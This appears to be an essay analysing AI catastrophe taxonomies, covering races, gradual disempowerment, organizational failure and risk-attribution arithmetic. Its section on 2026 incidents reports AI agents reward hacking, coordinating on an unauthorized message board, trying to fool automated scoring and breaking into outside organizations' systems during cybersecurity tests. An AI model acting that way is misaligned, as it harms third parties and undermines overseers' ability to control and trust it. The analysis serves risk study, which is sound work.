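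If a faulty sensor starts the exchange, though, the result is an accident, and the race is a risk factor. Shah and colleagues similarly discuss military AI under competitive pressure as a setting for severe mistakes. An exchange without any fault would have to resemble the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger attribute to competing investors running trading algorithms at the same time. In a military equivalent, each side instructs its system to answer any attack with slightly more force, and the two systems escalate the conflict while following their instructions exactly.

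One could still say that the generals made a mistake by not foreseeing this. The case doesn't fit neatly under structural risk either, because Shah and colleagues add that structural causes develop slowly enough for people to counteract them. Preventive war is therefore better evidence that a race has residual risk.

Critics can correctly reply that on general lists of existential risks, war already has its own entry and a race is simply one of the things that make it more likely. But a list of AI catastrophes that contains only misuse, misalignment and accidents has no place for a war over AGI. Bombing a data centre with ordinary missiles isn't misuse of AI, because the harm isn't done with AI. Even an attack with military AI wouldn't be misuse on Shah and colleagues' definition if the developer built the system for that purpose.

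A race that passes the residual test shows that the three-entry list is incomplete, but the missing entry need not be "race". It could be "war over AI", with the race recorded as one of its causes. This would fit the list better, since the other entries describe how the harm happens.

### Handing work and power to obedient AI

Competition might also lead people to gradually give up control to AI systems that do what their owners want. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for one version of this using natural selection. Selection happens whenever things vary, copies resemble their originals, and some variants leave more copies than others. AI systems would meet these conditions if companies kept copying and adapting whichever systems did best in the market. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this may favour selfish AI systems, which could eventually displace humanity because of their advantages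 over people.

In this form, the argument fails the residual test because a selfish AI system is misaligned. But selection can also act on companies. Suppose some companies require human approval for important decisions and grow by 5% a year, while others leave the decisions to AI and grow by 15%. If the cautious companies start with 90% of total output, the others overtake them after about 24 years and produce about 91% of the total after 50. This happens without any company changing its policy or any AI system pursuing a goal of its own.

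*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could end in catastrophe. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. Companies need customers, who have money mainly because companies need workers. If AI did the work instead, companies would have less reason to produce what people want, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

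If AI makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to companies that don't. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Even the worst governments and economies of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could end this dependence, so Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could be permanent and might end in extinction. They stress that this could happen without AI systems coordinating to seize power, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

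Critch and Krueger had described something similar in 2020. In their scenario, idealistic people set up companies that run without human staff, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Other such companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans then have nothing to trade and no influence over the companies, whose waste or resource use threatens human survival unless the leading companies coordinate to prevent it.

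Critch and Krueger put economic displacement among the social conditions in Tier 2, but they also say that a self-sustaining machine economy would itself be a case of uncoordinated development, a Tier 1 event. It can be both because they count any collection of automated decision-makers as an "AI system", including "societies of machines", and call a powerful system misaligned if humans can't survive its deployment. By these definitions, a machine economy that poisons the air is misaligned even if every company in it does what its founders wanted.

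One could therefore object that displacement is a form of misalignment, in an economy instead of a single AI system. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for both AI systems and societies. But the two kinds of misalignment require different checks. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model, so an expert could in principle find it by examining the model alone. In a machine economy, an expert might examine every model and find nothing wrong. Shah and colleagues accordingly list gradual loss of control under structural risks. The remedies also differ, since better training for AI systems wouldn't restore people's bargaining power, but new rules on taxes or ownership might.

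A catastrophe caused purely by competition could also fall outside Critch and Krueger's scheme. They count an AI system as prepotent only if humanity couldn't stop its effects even by unanimous agreement. For a long time, people might be able to stop displacement if they all agreed, yet fail to do so because each company or state was afraid to stop alone. Critch and Krueger mention AI that leads to extinction even though humanity could have prevented it at every point, but they don't focus on it. They suspect the distinction may not matter much, because unstoppable AI would probably be unsurvivable anyway.

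A race between developers is less clearly a cause of displacement. Most of the competition in these scenarios is between ordinary companies that use AI, and a treaty between the leading developers wouldn't stop two supermarkets from replacing their staff. Nor would it remove some of the other incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as the low cost of copying AI and the lighter taxes and regulation on it. A race would leave institutions less time to adapt, but that makes it only a risk factor for displacement. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining the AI race broadly enough to include companies that automate to keep up with one another.

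Jedlička doubts that people would let this happen. He argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have organized against technologies before and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of automation. That would make resistance difficult, but it could still succeed, so Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to give the scenario a lower probability. A lower probability doesn't affect the classification, because even an unlikely catastrophe adds to residual risk.

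### Smaller harms that add up

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe with no single large cause. As Jedlička summarizes it, her "perfect storm" combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and rights violations. Each does limited damage, but together they weaken institutions until a series of failures leads to an irreversible collapse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use this scenario to argue against racing, because rapid progress could bring one disruption after another.

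Speed matters because societies need time to recover. Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity to cope with disruptions, each disruption uses up 20, and the society recovers 10 a year. With one disruption every two years, it returns to 100 each time. With one every year, it loses a net 10 a year and reaches zero at the ninth disruption, even though each disruption is no worse than before. A race that doubled the rate of disruptions could therefore turn a series of tolerable problems into a collapse.

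But most of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's scenario fit existing categories. Cyberattacks, political manipulation and abusive surveillance are misuse. Some violations of rights are misalignment, at least as Shah and colleagues use the term, since they apply it to lending systems biased against minority groups. An analyst who looks only for catastrophic misuse would ignore these harms, because no single one is a catastrophe. This is a good reason to study how harms combine, but it doesn't help a race pass the residual test, which removes small misuses as well as large ones. If half the disruptions in the example were misuse, removing them would bring the society back to one disruption every two years, and it would never collapse.

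The remaining harms are mainly economic disruption and any loss of trust caused by life changing too fast. These might be enough to cause a collapse by themselves, but economic disruption would then be the main cause, and the scenario would be close to gradual displacement. The accumulation of smaller harms therefore adds little to the case for residual risk.

### One system or the whole society

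Whether displacement falls outside misuse, misalignment and accident depends on what "misalignment" describes. If it describes single AI systems, as it does for Shah and colleagues, people could lose control of the economy even if every system in it were aligned. A list of catastrophes would then need another entry, which could be called "race", "structural risk" or "gradual disempowerment". If "misalignment" can describe a whole society of systems, an economy that no longer supports human life is misaligned, and competition is one cause of the misalignment.

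Critch and Krueger's version of the broader meaning leaves out some of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It sets the threshold at survival, so an economy that kept people comfortable but powerless would not count as misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues would call that economy misaligned because they judge a system by how far it satisfies what people want.

Either meaning of misalignment works if an analyst uses it consistently. But an analyst might use the broad meaning to decide that displacement needs no separate entry, then use the narrow one to estimate the probability of misalignment, as the chance that a single AI system goes rogue. The total would then leave out displacement.

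Even if misalignment is defined in the broadest sense, to include a misaligned society of AI systems, a race could still lead to catastrophe without it through preventive war. A government could attack a rival's AGI project before the project had produced anything dangerous.

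## Is organizational failure the same kind of thing as a race?

A race occurs between organizations, with each developer or state hurrying because it fears that the others will get ahead. Organizational failure happens inside a developer or user of AI and can occur without a rival. A government laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI could still have confused procedures and managers who ignored warnings.

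The two also differ on the residual test. A race could lead to a preventive war over AI even if every AI system worked as intended. But organizational failure is by definition a failure to prevent harm, so the harm must have another source. If a company has careless managers, but nobody misuses its models, none of the models is misaligned and no accident happens, it is hard to say what the catastrophe would be. If the managers did harm on purpose, that would be misuse, which the test already excludes.

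The case for giving organizational failure its own entry on a list of catastrophes is therefore weaker than the case for giving a race one. It might still belong on the list if it were just another name for accidents, because the list could then use either name. Hendrycks and colleagues, who make "organizational risks" one of their four categories, describe them as accidents arising from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them.

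### Accidents without failure, and failure without accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A maintenance tag covered some of the lights that showed valve positions, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. The tag was harmless until the operators needed those lights. If Perrow is right, even a well-run organization will sometimes have accidents, so an accident does not prove that the organization failed.

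Other researchers replied by studying *high-reliability organizations*, which run dangerous systems such as aircraft carriers, nuclear reactors and air traffic control and avoid catastrophes. Their staff are preoccupied with failure, and they report their own mistakes, study near misses and plan for problems nobody has seen yet. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems that these habits work. An organization with a 2% chance of disaster each year has about a 67% chance of getting through 20 years without one, so some of the organizations researchers admire may just have been lucky.

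The two schools disagree about how much good management can lower the risk of an accident, but both hold that management changes the probability, as a risk factor does.

The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model helps to explain how organizational failure contributes to harm. An organization has several layers of defence, each with holes in it, and a fault does harm only if it gets through all of them. If there are three independent layers and each misses one fault in ten, one fault in a thousand gets through. If a weak safety culture makes every layer miss half the faults, one in eight gets through, or 125 times as many. The weak culture greatly increases the harm in this example, but only because there are faults for the layers to miss.

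Defences can also weaken gradually. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how cost pressure moves work towards the boundary of safe operation. In an invented example, a developer tests each new model for ten days. Fewer than six days would be inadequate, but nobody knows that. One team cuts a day and nothing goes wrong, so the next team treats nine days as normal and cuts another. After five releases the developer tests for only five days, although no manager decided to make testing inadequate.

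A race can create this kind of pressure, but so can a tight budget or an impatient minister. When a race does, it weakens the organization, which then lets an accident happen, so organizational failure is one step closer to the harm than the race is.

An organizational failure can also last for years without causing harm. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite, disclosed that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. This made the locks almost useless, yet nobody launched a missile without permission. A list of catastrophes should contain events, and the missile codes were a condition that made an unauthorized launch more likely.

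### Challenger and Chernobyl

Hendrycks and colleagues use disasters from other fields to argue that catastrophes happen even without much competition. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, when the US-Soviet space race had largely died down. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded that April, belonged to a state project that they say faced no pressure from international competition. In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Investigators traced the release to a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

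Sverdlovsk is a weaker example than the other two. Competition may not have rushed the maintenance, but rivalry between states was probably a major reason a military laboratory was handling anthrax. Challenger supports their argument better but also complicates it. They blame a culture at NASA that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. NASA was therefore in a hurry without a close rival, so ending the race between AI developers might not end the hurry inside each of them.

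Whether weak culture was a cause of these disasters or only a risk factor depends on whether we want to explain one disaster or disasters of that kind. Weak culture caused a particular disaster if the disaster would not have happened without it, and it is a risk factor if it makes such disasters more likely. It can be both, just as smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer and may also have caused a particular man's cancer.

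Managers launched Challenger despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. The same managers would probably have launched a sound shuttle successfully, and more cautious managers would have kept the flawed shuttle on the ground. The disaster resulted from the flaws and the weak culture together, so the culture was one of its causes, but the proximate cause was the shuttle's failure.

At Chernobyl, a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test involving the reactor's cooling system, and the reactor became unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention flaws in the reactor's design and operating procedures, and say only that a more questioning attitude "might have prevented" the explosion. A better crew could have run the test safely that night, but later crews would still have been operating a flawed reactor. Weak culture among the operators was probably a cause of the explosion that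 night, but only one factor in whether a reactor of that design would ever explode.

If the design flaw also counts as an organizational failure, on the part of the designers, then so does every accident involving a nuclear reactor or an advanced AI system, because organizations design, build and run all these systems. The term would then add nothing to "accident".

### AI agents that reached outside systems

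In July and August 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were working as *agents*, which can use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but they are unusually well documented cases of AI systems doing things nobody had asked for and organizations failing to stop them.

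The best-documented case happened at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the misaligned behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goals.

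Training had also given the models an incentive to cheat. OpenAI found that one agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software, had copied the hidden original and earned a reward for it. This general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. During the test, the difficulty of the hardest tasks seems to have led agents to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board.

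METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though their written reasoning showed they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents refused to take part.

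People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced the activity behind a monitoring alert to the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

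The company had also left these tests outside its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

These facts make it hard to call the events unexpected in Perrow's sense. In May, two months before the attack, agents had already encountered impossible tasks, kept trying to complete them and left messages for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the incident as a case of missed warnings. The warnings were probably harder to recognize at the time, since staff who handle many alerts cannot know which one will matter. Still, a high-reliability organization would have treated the June alert as a near miss and found out what the agents were doing before letting the test continue.

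Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its outside partner on the tests, the models had internet access even though their instructions said they didn't, so they did not have to break out of anything.

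Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its work on monitoring had also missed tests run by outside companies. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and recklessness. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to solve a test. Anthropic adds that the set-up probably contributed. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

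A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helps distinguish the models' conduct from the mistake about internet access. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and Anthropic reports that the model still took a series of unauthorized actions there. A misconfigured test environment can give a model the opportunity to do harm, but fixing the configuration does not change how the model behaves when someone gives it access on purpose.

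Meta's incident looks more like Anthropic's. In a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service. A letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raises questions about Meta as an organization, covering its containment, its monitoring and its procedures for authorizing weaker safeguards during tests. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international incident database, instead files the event under the "use and malfunction" of an AI system.

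Irregular's part in both cases shows a small gap in the definition of organizational failure, because the breakdown was between Anthropic and Irregular rather than inside one organization. It was nothing like a race, since the two were trying to cooperate.

### How three schemes would file the Hugging Face incident

An intent-based list sorts harms by who intended them, while Hendrycks and colleagues sort them by source into malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. A two-tier scheme separates what happened from the conditions that made it more likely.

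| Scheme | Where the incident goes | Does it get two labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-based list | Misalignment if an AI system's goals count as intent; accident if only people's intentions count | No, once the list has a rule about AI intent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' four categories | Organizational risks, because staff did not act on warnings; rogue AIs, because the agents cheated | Yes, and both are in the same list |
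| Two-tier scheme | Misalignment in the first tier; organizational failure in the second | Yes, but only the first-tier label counts towards a total |

The label "rogue AIs" fits because Hendrycks and colleagues use it for AI systems that pursue a flawed measure of success to extremes, among others. Both of their labels are accurate, and there is no need to choose between them. The July attack would not have happened if OpenAI's staff had stopped the test in June and kept it stopped, or if the agents had given up on the impossible tasks. Challenger likewise exploded both because the shuttle was flawed and because managers launched it.

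Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. An incident was an accident if the model mistook a real website for part of a simulation, but misalignment if the model recognized that the website was real and carried on. When Anthropic published its account in August, it had not determined how much the models had recognized. A two-tier scheme does not help choose between accident and misalignment, because both belong in the first tier.

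An accident can also produce misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers reversed the sign of a reward by mistake while cleaning up code, so training encouraged what it should have discouraged. The model learned overnight to write hateful and sexual text, and nobody stopped it. The coding error was an accident, the model's new goal was misaligned, and the lack of supervision was arguably an organizational failure. A list of mutually exclusive risks needs a rule for choosing between accident and misalignment here, but it doesn't need a rule for choosing between those and organizational failure if organizational failure has its own tier.

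The label may also depend on what investigators can examine. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' messages and reasoning, but their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Outsiders have checked much of the evidence about the agents' conduct, while the evidence about OpenAI's management comes mainly from OpenAI. This makes the case for misalignment look firmer than the case for organizational failure, whether or not it is.

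According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to look for root causes as well, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. Anthropic has since given six METR employees access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these employees are allowed to publish assessments of Anthropic's incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

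### What happens when the organization does something differently

If organizational failure is a risk factor, changing it should change the risk. Two experiments conducted after the incidents come close to testing this.

OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task during the same cybersecurity test. It reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. How OpenAI ran the model therefore had a large effect on misaligned behaviour. But leaving out the usual protections was not necessarily a failure, because OpenAI wanted to measure everything the model could do. Running the tests without adequate monitoring in place of those protections was more clearly a failure.

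Anthropic's experiment concerned an earlier stage, when models learn from rewards in simulated tasks called *training environments*. By spring 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, in which ordinary pressure to increase production gradually weakens the checks.

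To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that had rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Poor quality control can therefore help create a misaligned system as well as fail to contain one.

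Both companies were studying their own models, and OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary. Anthropic also exposed its model to a high concentration of bad environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ordinary lapses contributed to the real incidents, though Anthropic suspects they did to some extent.

### The event and its cause

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to calling organizational failure a risk factor themselves. In their abstract, they say organizational risks show how human factors and complex systems "can increase the chances of catastrophic accidents". An organizational failure that makes an accident more likely must be distinct from the accident.

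The paper's story about weak safety culture is plausible, but it ends in misuse rather than an accident. A company's chief risk officer warns that its next model could help hackers, and the other executives are unconcerned. The officer eventually resigns, and the company carries on. Terrorists then use a later model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. At Anthropic, poor quality control may have contributed to misalignment. Organizational failure is a condition that can lead to misuse, misalignment or accidents, and it is distinct from each of them.

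An accident is an event, and organizational failure is one of its possible causes. An exclusive list of AI catastrophes should include accidents and record organizational failure separately as a factor. Like a race, organizational failure is a risk factor, but it gives less reason to add an entry to the list, because the list already covers the accidents it allows.

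## What does each choice do to a risk estimate?

An analyst who wants a single figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe can either count competition as a separate risk, alongside misalignment and misuse, or adjust her estimates for those two to account for it. A hypothetical example shows how much the two resulting figures can differ.

Suppose a race happens with probability 80%. Misalignment causes a catastrophe with probability 6% if there is a race and 2% if there isn't. For misuse, the probabilities are 3% and 2%. The two catastrophes are independent once we know whether there is a race. The figures are causal, so preventing the race would lower both the 6% and the 3% to 2%.

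It helps to count possible futures. Out of 100,000, a race happens in 80,000.

| Catastrophe from | 80,000 futures with a race | 20,000 futures without | All 100,000 futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 4,800 | 400 | 5,200 |
| Misuse | 2,400 | 400 | 2,800 |
| Both | 144 | 8 | 152 |
| At least one of them | 7,056 | 792 | 7,848 |

With a race, the chance of escaping both catastrophes is 0.94 × 0.97, or 91.18%, which leaves an 8.82% chance of at least one. Without a race, the chance of escaping both is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, which leaves 3.96%. The total risk is the average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of a race:

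0.8 × 8.82% + 0.2 × 3.96% = 7.85%.

Ruling out a race would lower the total risk from 7.85% to 3.96%, a fall of 3.89 percentage points. The race's *attributable share*, the fraction of total risk that would disappear without it, is 3.89 / 7.85, or about half.

Epidemiologists often use a shortcut for this calculation, which appears in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*:

attributable share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

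Here p is the probability of exposure to the factor, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk with the factor divided by the risk without it. In the example, p is 0.8 and RR is 8.82 / 3.96, or 2.23, which again gives about half. An equally dangerous race with only a 20% chance of happening would account for about 20% of the total.

### Adding a row for the race

Now suppose the analyst gives the race its own row. She could enter at least three different numbers there, because the label "race" doesn't specify which one belongs.

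She could enter the residual risk of the race, which is zero here because the example includes only catastrophes from misalignment and misuse, not from other sources such as preventive war. She could enter the risk that ending the race would remove, which is 3.9%. Or she could enter the probability that a race and a catastrophe both happen, which is 7.1%. The last figure is much larger than the second because it includes catastrophes that would have happened without the race, as in 3,168 of the 7,056 futures that contain both.

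| What the race row means | Misalignment | Misuse | Race | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Risk removed by ending the race | 5.2% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| Any catastrophe during a race | 5.2% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 15.1% |

The true total is 7.85% in every case. The sums of 11.9% and 15.1% are too high because many catastrophes are counted under the race as well as under misalignment or misuse.

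Even 8.0% is slightly too high, although the race row is empty. The reason is the difference between a sum and a *union*, the probability that at least one of several things happens. Adding 5.2% and 2.8% counts the 152 futures with both catastrophes twice. The union counts them once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 5.2% + 2.8% − 0.15% = 7.85%.

When two catastrophes each have a small probability, the chance of both happening is tiny, so adding the probabilities gives a good enough estimate of the chance of at least one. The sum becomes useless when the probabilities are large. For two independent catastrophes with probabilities of 60% and 50%, the sum is 110%, but the probability of at least one is 80%.

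A sorting rule removes the overlap. If the analyst counts every future with both catastrophes only under misalignment, the misuse row falls to 2.65% and the two rows add up to the right total.

An analyst can also make a race row consistent by changing the other rows to match. She could list misalignment without a race (2%), misuse without a race (2%) and the extra risk from racing (3.9%). These add up to 7.9%, again slightly above the total because of a small overlap. But the misalignment row has now dropped from 5.2% to 2%. A complete solution to misalignment would still remove about five points of risk, leaving only the 2.8% from misuse, but a funder could easily read the new row to mean that alignment research can remove at most two.

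By the same method, ending all misuse would remove 2.6 points and ending the race would remove 3.9. The three figures are comparable, but they don't measure cost. They add up to 11.6 points, which is more than the total risk, because there is more than one way to prevent some catastrophes.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries. Overlap is fine in a catalogue, but assigning each entry a probability and adding them up would count some risks more than once.

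### Forgetting the race, or counting it twice

Leaving the race off the list of catastrophes avoids these problems, but the analyst still needs it in her calculation. Suppose she estimates misalignment and misuse directly from how developers test their models now, and reports a total of 7.85%. This figure is based on an 80% chance of a race, but readers can't tell. If the chance of a race later fell to 40%, perhaps because of a treaty, the total would fall to 5.9%, and people still quoting 7.85% wouldn't know it was out of date.

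The same omission can produce a false disagreement. One expert puts the risk of misalignment at 6% because he imagines hurried developers, and another puts it at 2% because she imagines careful ones. They may agree about everything except the chance of a race. Writing the total as a formula makes the assumption visible:

total risk = 3.96% + 4.86% × P(race).

The opposite mistake is to raise an estimate because of racing when it already accounts for racing. Suppose the analyst learns that a race is now certain. A race multiplies the risk by 2.23, so she multiplies 7.85% by 2.23 and gets 17.5%. But the 7.85% already included an 80% chance of a race. The correct figure is the risk given a race, 8.82%, which is only about one percentage point higher. The multiplier of 2.23 applies to an estimate that assumes no race, and few people who estimate the risk from AI assume this.

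Ord's guess that great-power war has an attributable share of about a tenth shows how to report a factor without this confusion. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he put total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, so ruling out such a war would remove about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. The one in six already includes the present chance of war, and without that chance the total would be 15%. Adding the 1.7 points to the one in six would give 18.3% and count the same catastrophes twice.

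The figure covers all kinds of existential risk, so it can't be used to estimate how much competition adds to the risk from AI. Ord's figure for AI is harder to adjust. He reaches one in ten by combining a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Ord labels this risk "unaligned AI", but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that it is unclear what the estimate includes. Ord also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and deliberate misuse of powerful AI, which he may or may not count in the one in ten. A reader who added a row for misuse might therefore count it twice. The same problem arises with competition, because Ord was estimating the risk in the actual world and so presumably included whatever racing he expected.

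### Routes with a shared cause

An analyst may also account for the race when she estimates each row but overlook it when she combines them, usually by assuming that the routes to catastrophe are independent. In the original example, treating 5.2% and 2.8% as independent changes the answer by only a hundredth of a percentage point at most.

The shared dependence on a race matters when the probabilities are large. Suppose there is an even chance of a race, and that misalignment and misuse each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe with a race and a 10% chance without one. Each then has an overall probability of 35%. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.65, or 57.8%. But a race raises both risks, so the correct calculation treats the two cases separately. The chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%, with a race and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, without one. The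 average is 51.5%.

Assuming independence overestimates the chance of at least one catastrophe because the race makes the two catastrophes more likely to occur in the same futures. Both happen in 18.5% of futures, compared with 12.3% if they were independent, so more futures have no catastrophe. When a disaster requires two failures together, as in the earlier example of containment and safe goals, assuming independence underestimates the risk.

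The gap grows with the number of routes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that "multiple independent risks" from AI development make a catastrophe more likely than a single risk would, and that racing makes catastrophes more likely in general. These claims are compatible if "independent" means only that solving one problem leaves the others unsolved, which seems to be their point when they say that alignment research removes only one of the five risks they discuss. But the risks can't all be statistically independent if racing raises them together. More routes still mean more risk, but with five routes and the same invented probabilities, the chance of catastrophe is 70%, while assuming independence gives 88%.

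*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that simpler risk models often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. A *Bayesian network* can avoid this assumption. It works like Barrett and Baum's influence diagram, with probabilities attached to each event (node). If the analyst draws arrows from the race to misalignment and misuse, the network does the separate calculations above.

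A Bayesian network helps account for a race only if the modeler draws arrows from the race to the things it affects. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses these networks to estimate losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. When any one of several techniques would be enough for a stage of an attack to succeed, it combines their probabilities with the union formula for independent events. Its starting node is an AI agent's score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Competition between developers might affect how soon attackers get a capable model and how well its safeguards work, so a modeler could add a node for the race with arrows to both. The paper describes its networks as a flexible starting point whose assumptions others can later relax.

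### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Attributable shares can add up to more than 100% when a disaster needs two conditions at once. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens only if developers are racing and one of them has a weak safety culture. Ending the race would prevent every such accident, so the race has an attributable share of 100%. Fixing the culture would also prevent every one, so weak safety culture has a share of 100% too. Both shares are correct, even though they add up to 200%.

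The same thing happens in a milder form if some accidents occur even when one or both conditions are absent. Suppose a race has an 80% chance of occurring and weak culture has an independent 50% chance. If an accident has a probability of 10% when both are present and 1% otherwise, the total risk is 4.6%. Removing either condition lowers it to 1%, so each has an attributable share of 78%. The shares add up to 157%, yet removing both conditions prevents no more accidents than removing one.

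Public health has dealt with this problem for years. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) points out that the 2017 Global Burden of Disease study attributed deaths from oesophageal cancer to five factors, including smoking and alcohol, and that their shares add up to 115.8%, which seems to leave no deaths for other causes to explain.

Lee and Wu solve this by giving the combination of factors its own share. They applied this method to deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, where many men both smoke and chew betel quid, a stimulant made with areca nut. They attribute 19.7% of the deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two acting together and 34.7% to neither, which adds up to 100%. Ending betel chewing would prevent the deaths attributed to betel quid alone and to the combination, or 45.6% of the total. In the invented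 accident example, the race alone and weak culture alone would each get nothing, the combination would get 78% and other causes would get 22%.

This division is exact but demanding, because it requires the risk under every combination of factors. There is a simpler rule for finding how much risk several factors account for together. One multiplies the fractions that each would leave behind:

joint share = 1 − (1 − share of factor 1) × (1 − share of factor 2) × …

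Lee and Wu apply this rule to oesophageal cancer and find that the five factors together account for about 75% of deaths. The rule assumes that the factors occur independently and that each multiplies the risk by the same amount whether or not the others are present. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries*, which uses the same rule for unhealthy foods, warns that the rule overestimates the combined share if people with one bad habit tend to have the others. In the accident example, the rule would give 95% instead of 78%, because the race has no effect unless the culture is weak.

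Competition and organizational failure probably violate both assumptions. Racing can weaken a developer's safety culture, so racing and weak culture tend to occur together, and part of the harm from racing comes through the weakened culture. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* calls for care with this kind of link between factors. An analyst who removes the race from her calculation must also lower the chance of weak culture by the amount the race added. If she holds the culture fixed, she will underestimate how much the race contributes to the risk.

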